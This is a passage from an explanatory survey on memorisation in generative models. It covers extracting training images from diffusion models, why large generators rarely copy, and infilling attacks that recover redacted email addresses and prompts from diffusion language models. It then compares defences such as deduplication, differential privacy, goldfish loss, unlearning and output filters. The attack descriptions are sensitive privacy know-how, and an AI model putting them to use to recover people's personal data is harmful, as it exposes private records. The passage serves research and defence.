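| OpenAI-DDPM | Diffusion | 301 | 2.9 |
| DDPM | Diffusion | 232 | 3.2 |
| StyleGAN-ADA | GAN | 150 | 2.9 |
| E2GAN | GAN | 95 | 11.3 |
| NDA | GAN | 70 | 12.6 |
| DiffBigGAN | GAN | 57 | 4.6 |
| WGAN-ALP | GAN | 49 | 13.0 |

At equal quality, the diffusion model reproduced twice as many training images as the best GAN. Better models generally copied more, although DiffBigGAN was an exception.

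Some images seem easy to memorise whatever the method. In separate experiments on CIFAR-10, the researchers recovered 1,280 images from diffusion models and 361 from a GAN. The two sets shared 244 images, when chance would give about ten.

### Later measurements

Stable Diffusion 1.4 and Imagen date from 2022. Later work has produced more efficient attacks but little evidence about how much current generators memorise. In *A Reproducible Extraction of Training Images from Diffusion Models*, Webster (2023) matched the earlier attack with several orders of magnitude less computation, and also extracted images from Stable Diffusion 2.0, Deep Image Floyd and Midjourney v4. Some were "template" copies, in which most of a training image reappears but part changes. Newer systems produced these even when their developers had removed duplicates from the training data.

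Much of the later research uses the same 500 captions, collected for Stable Diffusion 1.4. *Demystifying Foreground-Background Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2025) explains that no such collection exists for newer models. Even the examples for the old model need cleaning. *From Modes to Memories* (2026) removed duplicates and captions that did not match their images from Webster's examples, leaving 70 whole copies and 24 template copies.

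*You Don't Need All That Attention* (2026) tested the 500 captions on Stable Diffusion 3. Only 39 produced an image with a similarity score above 0.3, a loose standard, since other researchers require 0.7 for a whole copy. Stable Diffusion 3 may have memorised different images, so this result does not show that it memorises little.

An attacker may be able to extract training images without captions. Sharma and Martiniani (2026), in *Cyclic Denoising Reveals Ultrastable Memories in Diffusion Models*, repeatedly added noise to a picture and had Stable Diffusion 1.4 remove it, using each result as the next starting point. In a run of 10,000 cycles, the picture settled into an image of a room with a yellow chair, stayed that way for more than 2,000 cycles, and later settled into a scene with a white couch. A reverse image search found near-copies of both on shopping sites, where sellers paste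 different artworks onto the same photograph of a room. Such images differ in one region, so a filter for exact duplicates would miss them, as it misses near-copies of text. The attack requires control over how much noise the program adds and removes, which ordinary black-box access does not provide.

### Two networks, nearly the same face

If a denoiser that perfectly minimises its training loss can only copy training examples, something must keep real generators from reaching that minimum. Marion and Wu group the proposed explanations into three kinds: the network is too small for its dataset, its architecture favours smooth solutions, or training stops before the loss reaches its minimum.

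Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations*, tested how much a generator's output depends on its training images. They trained two networks on separate sets of face photographs, without duplicates, and had both generate a picture from the same noise. When trained on up to 100 photographs, each network reproduced one of them. With 1,000, each produced a distorted version of one. With 100,000, the two networks generated almost the same face, which did not resemble any photograph in either set.

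The networks' training sets had no photographs in common, so the face both networks generated must come from general features of the data and from how such networks learn. The test would not detect a model that copies only a few heavily repeated images, because the researchers had removed duplicates.

### The two training times

Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, showed that the length of training also matters. They trained networks on between 128 and 32,768 small greyscale faces, and regularly checked the quality of the generated images and the share that were copies. An image counted as a copy if its nearest training image was less than a third as far away as the second nearest. For a network with 4 million parameters and n training images, the results were roughly:

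good images appear after 100,000 steps, whatever the value of n

copying begins after 300 × n steps

With 1,000 training faces, copying therefore begins after about 300,000 steps, and a developer who stops between 100,000 and 300,000 steps gets a model that generates good new faces. With 32,768 faces, copying would begin after almost 10 million steps. With fewer than about 330 faces, the network starts to copy before it can generate good images.

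Bonnaire and colleagues used the entire dataset at every training step, so that every image came up equally often whatever the dataset's size. The point at which copying began still rose in proportion to n, the number of training images. The delay on larger datasets therefore can't be explained by each image coming up less often.

Urfin, Bonnaire and colleagues (2026), in *First Learn, Then Memorize*, explain the two times mathematically for a simplified, extremely wide network. Suppose there are n images of d pixels, and the network trains on m noisy versions of each. Leaving out constants, the time needed to learn a pattern is

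time ≈ nm / (d × strength of the pattern)

All nm noisy versions (m for each of n images) contribute to a pattern that many images share, so its strength is about nm/d. The n cancels in the time needed to learn the pattern, so that time does not depend on the size of the dataset. Only the m noisy versions of one image contribute to its own details, so their strength is about m and the time needed to learn them is about n/d. Training on ten times as many images therefore delays memorisation tenfold without delaying the learning of general patterns.

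The researchers also tested this explanation on an ordinary network trained on 256 faces. With a penalty that suppressed only the weak patterns, the network produced no copies for 10,000 steps. Without the penalty, about half of the generated images were copies by step 10,000.

### How far does this explain large generators?

The networks in the experiments by Bonnaire and colleagues had at most 16 million parameters, far fewer than Stable Diffusion. But *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) gives some evidence from a larger model, Stable Diffusion 2.1. After 8,192 steps of fine-tuning, the model's images were still diverse. By step 262,144, their similarity to the training images had doubled and some were copies.

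Marion and Wu argue that large generators do not copy most of their training images largely because large datasets delay copying and training stops early. Their theory is less informative about the exceptions because it describes datasets of distinct images, whereas the copies from Stable Diffusion mostly came from images with many duplicates. Larger networks also begin to copy sooner, so a stopping point that is safe for one model may be too late for a bigger one.

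A developer who monitors only image quality can miss when a model starts to copy its training images. In Marion and Wu's experiments on CIFAR-10, the FID, an image-quality score, was nearly the same whether they compared the generated images with training images or with new ones, even after the model had begun to copy. The copying was detectable from the loss on held-out images, which started to rise above the training loss.

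### Typical images are copied first

In *Diffusion Models Preferentially Memorize Prototypical Examples*, Aparicio Rodriguez, Borovykh and colleagues (2026) found that diffusion models memorise typical examples before rare ones, although the long-tail theorem might suggest the opposite. They trained models on 20,000 strings from an artificial grammar that allows more than 6 billion, so a generator that sampled fairly from the grammar would almost never repeat a training string by chance. Although every training string was unique, the models first copied those made of common fragments. Datasets with more rare combinations took longer to memorise, and experiments on images also showed that some examples are copied before others.

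The models overused fragments from the training data before they copied whole strings. To measure this, the researchers corrected for the fragments that a fair generator would repeat anyway:

copying rate = (share of output fragments found in training − share expected by chance) / (1 − share expected by chance)

If the training data contains 20% of all valid fragments of some kind, and 36% of the fragments the model generates appear in the training data, the copying rate is (0.36 − 0.20)/(1 − 0.20), or 20%.

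Membership inference ranks training images differently from extraction. Nasr and colleagues found that the training images easiest to detect in models trained on CIFAR-10 were extremely unusual. As with text, an example can be easy to detect without being extractable.

### Language models that fill gaps

Some newer language models also work by diffusion. They are trained to restore randomly hidden tokens, much as image diffusion models are trained to remove noise from pixels. They can fill gaps anywhere in a text over several steps, using the words on both sides. A discoverable-extraction test supplies only a prefix, so it covers only one way to query such a model.

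Luo, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models*, extended the test to any pattern of gaps. They also proved that filling the gaps in more steps makes a model more likely to restore the exact passage, provided that correct context never makes the remaining tokens harder to predict. Suppose two tokens are missing, and the model gives each correct one a probability of 0.5, or 0.9 once the other is in place. Filling both at once gives a 25% chance of getting both right (0.5 × 0.5), while filling them one after the other gives a 45% chance (0.5 × 0.9).

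In one study, researchers fine-tuned language models on the Enron emails and counted how many of 3,000 email addresses an attacker would have at least a 50% chance of recovering in 10,000 attempts. LLaDA-8B, a diffusion language model with 8 billion parameters, yielded 9 addresses when it filled in all the missing tokens in one step and 179 when it filled them in one at a time. But when given only the preceding text, diffusion models leaked less than ordinary language models. A diffusion model with 1.1 billion parameters yielded at most 16 addresses, while an ordinary model of the same size, trained on the same data, yielded 213.

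*Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Language Models via Infilling* shows that prompting a model only with prefixes understates the risk of extraction. The researchers fine-tuned LLaDA-8B on 10,000 passages, then gave it 50 out of 100 tokens and tested whether it could restore the rest exactly. It did so in 0.18% of cases when given the first 50 tokens, and in 0.41% when given the first 25 and the last 25. Both rates are low, but the second is more than double the first for the same amount of revealed text.

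The difference matters more for redacted documents. In another experiment, the attacker has a copy of the training emails with the addresses blacked out, perhaps because a court ordered their release, and asks the model to fill the gaps. The table gives the share of addresses recovered exactly, with an ordinary model of similar size for comparison:

| What the attacker does | LLaDA-8B (diffusion) | Llama 2 7B (ordinary) |
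|---|---|---|
| Supplies only the text before the address | 16.3% | 35.9% |
| Samples 16 guesses and ranks them using the text after it | 23.4% | 49.9% |
| Has the model fill the gap directly | 40.5% | Not possible |

Before fine-tuning, LLaDA-8B filled only 1.4% of the gaps correctly, so most of the 40.5% after fine-tuning must come from memorisation rather than guessing addresses from names. The ordinary model still leaked more when each model was tested with the attack that worked best on it. Gap-filling therefore removes most of the apparent safety advantage of diffusion models, but these results do not show that they are riskier.

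An attacker can also use gap-filling to recover a prompt from its response. After fine-tuning on pairs of prompts and responses, LLaDA-8B reconstructed 3.4% of the prompts exactly from the responses alone, though some of those prompts may have been easy to guess. Someone who obtained a chatbot's answer might recover a private question from its training data this way. The leaked emails and prompts all came from models that had just trained on the target data, for one epoch in the experiments by Luo and colleagues and five in the infilling study. Neither study measured how much LLaDA-8B leaks from its original training data, which its developers have not published.

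### Faces from a classifier

A classifier outputs a label, often with a confidence score for each class, so it cannot output a training example directly. But in 2015, Matt Fredrikson, Somesh Jha and Thomas Ristenpart recovered blurred but recognisable faces from a face-recognition model, given only a person's name and access to the model. Their program repeatedly adjusted an image to raise the model's confidence that it showed the person. Someone who can only send queries can estimate which adjustments help by changing the pixels slightly and checking whether the score rises.

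This is model inversion, so it normally produces a likeness rather than a training photograph. The two can be the same when a class has only one example, which is why a similar search recovered nearly all the bits of the singletons in the artificial task that Brown and colleagues studied.

Membership inference also tends to work less well on classifiers than on diffusion models. Nasr and colleagues report that, at a false-positive rate of 1%, the likelihood ratio attack identified more than 70% of the training images of a CIFAR-10 diffusion model, but less than 20% for classifiers trained on the same data. They suggest that this is partly because diffusion models often train for much longer.

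An attacker learns even less from each query if the service returns only the label. A confidence score changes a little with almost any change to the image, but the label usually stays the same, so the attacker cannot tell whether an adjustment helped. The attacker can still search for the point where the label changes, but needs many more queries to learn as much.

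## Which defences work, and what do they cost?

Developers can act against memorisation when they prepare the data, during training, after training, or in the service that handles users' queries. Acting early protects more, because nobody can recover text that the model never stored, even with the weights. But it requires retraining the model, so companies often rely on later, weaker measures. The usual remedies for overfitting, such as dropout, hardly help.

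### Removing duplicates from the data

Models mostly recite text they have trained on many times, so the obvious first step is to delete the extra copies. In *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021) found that this was harder than developers had assumed. The makers of C4, a large collection of web pages, had already removed repeated paragraphs, yet one 61-word sentence about wedding design still occurred 61,036 times.

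Lee and colleagues wrote two tools. One builds a suffix array, the alphabetical index described earlier, in which copies of the same string end up next to each other. A single pass through the index finds every string of at least 50 tokens that occurs more than once. The other tool looks for pairs of documents that are nearly the same, which it measures by

J = five-token sequences found in both documents ÷ five-token sequences found in either

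Comparing all pairs among 360 million documents would take too long. The tool therefore uses MinHash, which gives each document a short numerical signature and compares only documents whose signatures partly match. With Lee and colleagues' settings, the chance that a pair gets this far is

1 − (1 − J²⁰)⁴⁵⁰

The chance that the tool flags two documents as possible near-duplicates is 99.5% if their Jaccard similarity is 0.8, 30% if it is 0.7 and under 2% if it is 0.6. The tool then checks each flagged pair more carefully.

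The researchers trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on C4 before and after cleaning, and had each one write 100,000 samples without a prompt. The table gives the share of output tokens that belonged to a 50-token match with the training data:

| Training data | After one epoch | After two epochs |
|---|---|---|
| Original C4 | 1.93% | 1.57% |
| Near-identical documents removed | 0.19% | 0.26% |
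| Repeated strings removed | 0.14% | 0.17% |

Models trained on deduplicated data predicted new text as well as those trained on the original data, and sometimes better. The smaller datasets also made training cheaper. However, Lee and colleagues warn that deleting repeated strings can remove an author's credit while leaving the author's text.

*Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models* (Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel, 2022) showed why deduplication has such a large effect. The models tested generated a string that occurred ten times in the training data about 1,000 times as often as one that occurred once, so removing some copies of a string cuts its leakage by more than the share removed. The researchers also took a million samples from each of two of Lee and colleagues' models. The model trained on the original data produced 1,427,212 distinct 400-character training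 strings, and the one trained with repeated strings removed produced 68,090, about a twentieth as many.

### What deduplication misses

Those 68,090 strings show that deduplication does not eliminate the problem. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* reports that deduplication cut memorisation about threefold for passages that had occurred fewer than 35 times, but did not help with passages that had occurred more than about 100 times. The researchers suspect that any method fast enough for hundreds of gigabytes of text will miss some copies.

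Near-copies are the main gap in deduplication. If every tenth token of a 100-token document is changed, the two versions are still 90% identical, but each change breaks five of the 96 five-token sequences. The versions then share 46 of the 146 distinct sequences across both, so J is about 0.32 and MinHash has less than a one in ten million chance of flagging the pair. The other tool also misses the pair, because the longest run they share is nine tokens. Yet in the experiments described earlier, a near-copy with ten plausible replacements contributed about 65% as much to memorisation as an exact copy.

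Shilov and colleagues found that replacing four evenly spaced tokens out of 100 was enough to escape a tool that deletes 50-token matches. A model fine-tuned on ten such versions of a sequence memorised it almost as well as a model fine-tuned on ten exact copies. A membership inference attack had an AUC of about 0.87 for the altered versions, compared with 0.90 for exact copies and 0.59 for a single copy. A stricter tool would catch more of these versions but also delete more legitimate text that follows a template.

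Deduplication also does not protect a secret that occurs once in a small dataset when a company trains on that dataset for many epochs. Developers can search for such secrets and mask them, but Carlini and colleagues point out in *The Secret Sharer* that no list of patterns covers every format and typing error.

### How differential privacy works

Differential privacy limits the influence of every example, whether or not anyone has recognised it as sensitive. Training involves random choices, so the same data can lead to many different models. A training procedure A is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one example, and any set S of possible models,

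Pr[A(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[A(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Adding or removing one example can therefore make any outcome at most e^ε times as likely, apart from a tiny allowance δ. If ε is 0, the example has no influence beyond that allowance, and if ε is 2, the factor is about 7.4. No other defence in this section offers a limit that applies to anything an attacker could do with the model, including attacks that use the weights or that nobody has invented yet.

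The standard method is DP-SGD, a modified form of gradient descent. *Towards Privacy-Preserving Code Generation* (2025) lists four differences from ordinary training:

1. **Sampling.** Each example enters a batch at random, with a fixed probability.
2. **Clipping.** The program calculates a separate gradient for every example and shortens any that is longer than a limit C.
3. **Noise.** The program averages the clipped gradients and adds random noise, usually from a bell curve.
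4. **Accounting.** The program keeps track of the total privacy loss over all the training steps.

Suppose the clipping threshold C is 1. An ordinary email has a gradient of length 0.5, and an email with a card number has one of length 20 because the model predicts the digits badly. Clipping shortens the second gradient to 1, which reduces that email's influence on the weights from 40 times that of the ordinary email to twice, and the added noise helps to hide the influence that remains.

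### What epsilon limits

Liu and colleagues, in *Beyond Indistinguishability*, give a bound that turns ε into a risk. If an attacker could guess a secret with probability p₀ without the model, the probability of guessing it with the model is at most

e^ε ÷ (e^ε − 1 + 1/p₀) + δ

For a random four-digit code, p₀ is 1 in 10,000. With an ε of 2, the bound is 7.39 ÷ (6.39 + 10,000), or about 1 in 1,350. The table gives the highest possible success rate for two kinds of secret, leaving out δ:

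| ε | Four-digit code | Nine-digit number |
|---|---|---|
| No access to the model | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 billion |
| 2 | 1 in 1,350 | 1 in 135 million |
| 8 | 23% | 1 in 335,000 |
| 16 | 99.9% | 1 in 114 |

An ε of 16 therefore guarantees almost nothing for a short code, although the actual leakage may be far below the bound.

The guarantee of differential privacy covers a single example. If the same secret occurs in seven examples, the effective ε is seven times as large, so an ε of 2 becomes 14 and the bound for a four-digit code rises to 99%. Kandpal and colleagues therefore argue that developers still need to remove duplicates when they use differential privacy.

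Differential privacy also does not prevent a model from producing text that was already likely. If a model trained without a particular copy of a famous passage would produce it 30% of the time, an ε of 2 allows up to 76% when that copy is included in the training data. Differential privacy is therefore much better suited to protecting a private record than to keeping a bestseller out of a model's output.

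### The first test on canaries

*The Secret Sharer* includes an early trial of DP-SGD. Carlini and colleagues inserted one canary into the Penn Treebank news text and trained the same small network with different amounts of noise:

| Training | ε | Test loss | Exposure (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | – | 1.17 | 31.0 |
| Private | 1,000,000,000 | 1.26 | 2.8 |
| Private | 200,000,000 | 1.32 | 3.2 |
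| Private | 89 | 1.34 | 2.1 |
| Private | 5.26 | 1.41 | 1.8 |
| Private | 1.21 | 1.59 | 2.3 |
| Private | 0.65 | 1.69 | 1.1 |

Only the ordinary network allowed extraction. The private networks took 10 to 100 times as long to train, and their test loss was 8% to 44% higher. The differences in exposure among the private networks mean little, since about one in nine sequences that were never in the data would score 3.2 bits or more.

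Training with differential privacy reduced exposure by 28 bits even at an ε of a billion, which provides no meaningful privacy guarantee. Clipping gradients and adding a little noise were enough to stop this kind of memorisation. Liu and colleagues found a similar pattern when they fine-tuned GPT-2 on the Enron emails. Differential privacy reduced extraction, but lowering ε further did not reduce it by orders of magnitude. A developer can therefore get much of the measured benefit with a fairly small loss of accuracy. A small ε mainly adds protection against attacks that the tests did not include.

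### A language model with differential privacy throughout

Google's *VaultGemma* (2025) describes a one-billion-parameter model that was, at release, the largest open-weight model trained from the start with differential privacy. Google trained it on the 13-trillion-token mixture used for Gemma 2. Its privacy guarantee is ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens.

The guarantee applies to each sequence separately, not to a whole document or person. Google's program split long documents into several sequences and could include the same document up to seven times. Someone whose phone number appears in many places therefore has much weaker protection than the headline figure indicates.

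To measure memorisation, Google gave the model the first 50 tokens of about a million training passages. The model never reproduced the next 50 tokens, either exactly or within a 10% edit distance. Every ordinary Gemma model in the comparison did so for some passages.

The loss of accuracy was large:

| Test (score in %) | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-E (school science questions) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
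| HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

Google describes VaultGemma as comparable to ordinary models from about five years earlier. Differential privacy explains only part of the gap between VaultGemma and Gemma 3, because Gemma 3 also had a newer training recipe. The largest relative loss was in general knowledge, which depends most on storing particular facts.

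Noise does less damage when averaged over more examples, so VaultGemma used batches of about 518,000 sequences. Training processed about 53 trillion tokens over 100,000 steps, which required a very large amount of computation for such a small model.

A less demanding option is to apply differential privacy only during fine-tuning. This protects the records used for fine-tuning but not the original training data, which the model may already have memorised. *VaultGemma* warns that calling such a model "private" can create a false sense of security.

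### More false statements

Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, found that private models make more false statements, in addition to any loss of rare facts. They fine-tuned GPT-J on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles, had it write articles from the titles, and used another language model to check each claim against the original article.

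On AI topics that GPT-J could not have known about, ordinary fine-tuning raised the share of correct claims from 32.9% to 37.7%. With differentially private fine-tuning, the share was 33.8% at an ε of 16 and 31.6% at an ε of 8, the latter no better than before fine-tuning. The automatic checker often disagreed with human judges about individual claims, but human ratings of a smaller sample also favoured the model with ordinary fine-tuning.

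VaultGemma showed a bigger effect. On recent science topics, 39.5% of its claims were correct, compared with 50.4% for Gemma 3. GPT-2 scored 39.1%, although OpenAI released it before the articles on those topics were written.

The researchers think the noise flattens the model's predictions, shifting some probability from the right answer to wrong ones. To find out how often a fact must be repeated for a model to learn it under differential privacy, they trained GPT-2 on invented facts, such as the capitals of fictional places. Without differential privacy, it learned facts that appeared once per epoch. With an ε of 13 or less, it learned none of them, even those that appeared 60 times in each of 15 epochs. The dataset was small and artificial, which is a hard case for this method, but the result illustrates the basic difficulty that clipping and noise hinder the learning of useful facts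 as well as private ones.

### Why rare groups lose most

VaultGemma's settings allow a rough calculation of what the noise hides. Training used each sequence about four times on average, so a single sequence could push the weights by at most 4C in total. In any one direction, the noise had a standard deviation of about 0.61C per step and built up over 100,000 steps to

0.61C × √100,000 ≈ 190C

This far exceeds the push from one sequence. A pattern shared by 50 sequences could push by up to 200C, about as much as the noise, while one shared by a million would stand out clearly. (The calculation ignores changes in the learning rate and the fact that gradients shrink as the model learns.)

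Clipping makes the imbalance worse. A model predicts unusual examples badly, so they tend to have the longest gradients and lose the most when clipping shortens them. Rare examples can matter a great deal to accuracy on similar new cases, so a private model is likely to be least accurate for people in small or unusual groups. Li and colleagues similarly argue in their survey that privacy methods which stop a model from memorising errors also discard unusual but valid examples needed for fairness between groups.

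### Skipping tokens during training

The "goldfish loss" is a much less demanding change to training. Hans, Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Be like a Goldfish, Don't Memorize! Mitigating Memorization in Generative LLMs*, leave about one token in every k out of the loss. The model still uses those tokens as context for later ones, but is never trained to predict them at that point in the passage. When it later starts to reproduce the passage, it has to predict each skipped token from what it has learned more generally, and a wrong prediction usually leads the output away from the original.

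Small uncertainties compound over a long passage. If a model gives each memorised token a probability of 0.999, it reproduces 256 tokens in a row 77% of the time. If training skipped a third of those tokens, and the model gives each skipped token a probability of 0.95, the figure falls to about 1%.

Hans and colleagues use a number calculated from the preceding 13 tokens to decide whether to skip the next one, so the same wording has the same gaps wherever it appears. If the gaps varied, the model could learn from one copy what was skipped in another.

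The goldfish loss leaves some tokens out of the loss calculation during training. In an extreme test, a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model trained for 100 epochs on 100 Wikipedia articles. After ordinary training, the model could recite 84 of them, but when the loss skipped one token in four, it could recite none. In a more realistic test, the training data contained 20 billion tokens, including 2,000 Wikipedia passages repeated 50 times each. A model trained with the goldfish loss reproduced the passages hardly better than one that had never been trained on them.

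Models trained with some tokens skipped scored about the same on standard tests as models trained the ordinary way. But they learn from fewer tokens, so a developer who skips one in four needs about a third more text to reach the same loss.

Skipping some tokens in the training loss prevents long recitations, but not memorisation in general. Membership inference worked almost as well as it did without the defence. Short secrets are also poorly protected. If a code is four tokens long and training skips one token in four, there is a 32% chance (0.75⁴) that none of the code is skipped. If one digit is skipped, an attacker can find it in at most ten guesses. The defence is also weaker against near-copies. An edit can change which of the next 13 tokens are skipped, so the model can learn from one version the tokens that were skipped in another.

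### Memorising in removable parts

Another approach lets the network memorise, but in a part that the developer can remove. In 2025, Gaurav Ghosal, Pratyush Maini and Aditi Raghunathan proposed a design called memorisation sinks. Each training document switches on its own small set of neurons, the same ones every time it recurs, while all documents share the rest of the network. Details specific to one document tend to collect in its own neurons, which the developer switches off after training.

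In tests on models with around a billion parameters, this method reduced memorisation while the models still generalised well. It avoids having to search an ordinary network for memorised text, which is difficult because the text isn't stored in a single place. But the training program has to recognise when a document recurs, so near-copies could again be a problem.

### Training a finished model not to recite

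A developer who cannot afford to retrain a model from scratch can train the finished model further. ParaPO, which Tong Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025, trains the model on pairs of a memorised passage and its paraphrase, which raises the probability of the paraphrase relative to the original.

Liu and colleagues measured ParaPO's effect on the extraction of passages from books. They estimated how many queries each passage would require from an ideal attacker, one who always chose the best settings for the next token. About 20% of passages could be extracted from the base version of Llama 3.1 8B within 2³² queries, or roughly 4 billion, compared with 0.4% from a version with both instruction training and ParaPO. The comparison does not separate the effects of the two kinds of training.

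*Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) compared extra training after the fact with differential privacy on models that had memorised personal details. Differential privacy did better in some cases, but the extra training was quicker and more stable, and it protected better when the attacker sampled many outputs. In one setting, a model trained with differential privacy revealed no personal details under greedy decoding, with or without the extra training.

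Training of this kind changes what a model tends to output, but the memorised text may remain in the weights. Fine-tuning made Llama 3.1 405B again reproduce long passages that instruction training had suppressed, and the same attack may work against ParaPO.

### Unlearning and how to reverse it

The simplest unlearning method, gradient ascent, runs training backwards on a passage, moving the weights in the direction that raises its loss.

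A passage can look forgotten after a small change to the model. Suppose a model gives every token in a 50-token passage a probability of 0.99, and unlearning lowers one token's probability to 0.3 and raises an alternative's to 0.6. Greedy decoding picks the wrong token there, so an ordinary extraction test finds nothing. But someone who supplies the correct token can still extract the rest. This is consistent with the earlier finding that models reproduced much more of "unlearned" passages when researchers changed where the prompt began.

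Further training can also undo unlearning. In 2024 Shengyuan Hu and colleagues took a model that had "forgotten" text from the Harry Potter books and trained it briefly on general information about the series. The model began to output memorised passages again. Anyone can do this to an open-weight model, and a customer may be able to do it through a company's fine-tuning service. Stronger unlearning might remove more of the memorised text, but it tends to damage the model's ordinary use of language.

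### The privacy onion effect

The surest way to remove an example's influence is to delete it and retrain the model from scratch. This protects the person whose data was deleted but may expose someone else. In 2022 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues removed the images most vulnerable to membership inference from a training set and retrained the model. Other images that had been safe became vulnerable to the same attack. The researchers called this the privacy onion effect, because removing one layer of vulnerable examples exposes another.

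An example's risk depends partly on what else is in the data. Removing the strangest images may leave the next strangest with fewer similar images, making the model rely more on each one. Deleting the email addresses described earlier had the same effect in a language model.

Adding data may also raise the risk. In fine-tuning experiments by Schwarzschild and colleagues, canaries had higher exposure when the data also contained canaries that were repeated more often. A developer therefore cannot assume that a record found safe in testing will remain safe after the dataset changes.

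Deleting exposed records one batch at a time is therefore an unreliable defence. Differential privacy avoids this problem because it limits how much each example can influence the model, whatever the rest of the data contains.

### Filters and query limits

A company can also leave the model unchanged and filter its output. The filter compares the text with a list of protected passages and, when it finds a match, stops generation or forces a different word. To save space, the list can be stored in a Bloom filter, a compact table that never misses an exact match but occasionally reports a false one.

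An output filter with a complete list of the text to block can guarantee that no exact match of the chosen length gets out, but altered copies still pass. A filter that blocks runs of 50 tokens has no effect on a model that changes every fiftieth token, although 98% of the text is copied. Daphne Ippolito and colleagues showed in 2022 that models often produce slightly altered versions of their training text when a filter blocks exact copies, and concluded that such filters give a false sense of privacy.

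A filter that ignored capitals and punctuation would catch more memorised text. Ignoring them also helped researchers search web text for the book passages recovered from fine-tuned models. But broader matching also blocks more harmless text, such as common phrases and lawful quotations. And a filter that visibly cuts off an answer can reveal that a passage is on the protected list.

Query limits slow extraction. If each account is limited to 1,000 queries a day, a passage that needs 100,000 attempts takes 100 days to extract with one account, or one day with 100. Limits don't protect a passage that appears on every second attempt.

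Companies can also restrict users' access to token probabilities and sampling settings. Liu and colleagues found that such restrictions, together with instruction training and ParaPO, reduced the share of book passages that could be extracted with 2³² queries from 0.4% to 0.03%. The restrictions also limit honest users, including outside researchers who need probabilities to audit a model. Like filters, they have no effect on anyone who has the model's weights.

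| Defence | What it guarantees | What it only reduces | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deduplication | Nothing about the trained model | Recitation of repeated text, often by a factor of ten or more | Very little; may delete credits and useful repetition |
| Differential privacy | A limit on the influence of each example, against any attack | Leakage of text that occurs in many examples | Much more computation, lower accuracy (especially on rare facts and groups), more false statements |
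| Goldfish loss | Nothing | Long exact recitations | About a third more training text when it skips one token in four |
| Memorisation sinks | Nothing | Recitation of recurring documents | A special training design; the program must recognise recurring documents |
| ParaPO | Nothing | Word-for-word output | Extra training; may weaken wanted quotation |
| Unlearning | Nothing | Output of chosen passages under familiar prompts | Damage to ordinary language; further training can reverse it |
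| Deletion and retraining | The new model has not trained on the deleted example | Leakage of the same details from other copies | A full training run; may expose other examples |
| Output filter | No exact match with a listed passage, within that service | Altered copies, if the matching is loose | False alarms; may reveal what is on the list |
| Query limits | A cap on attempts per account | Extraction of passages the model rarely produces | Less access for honest users and auditors |
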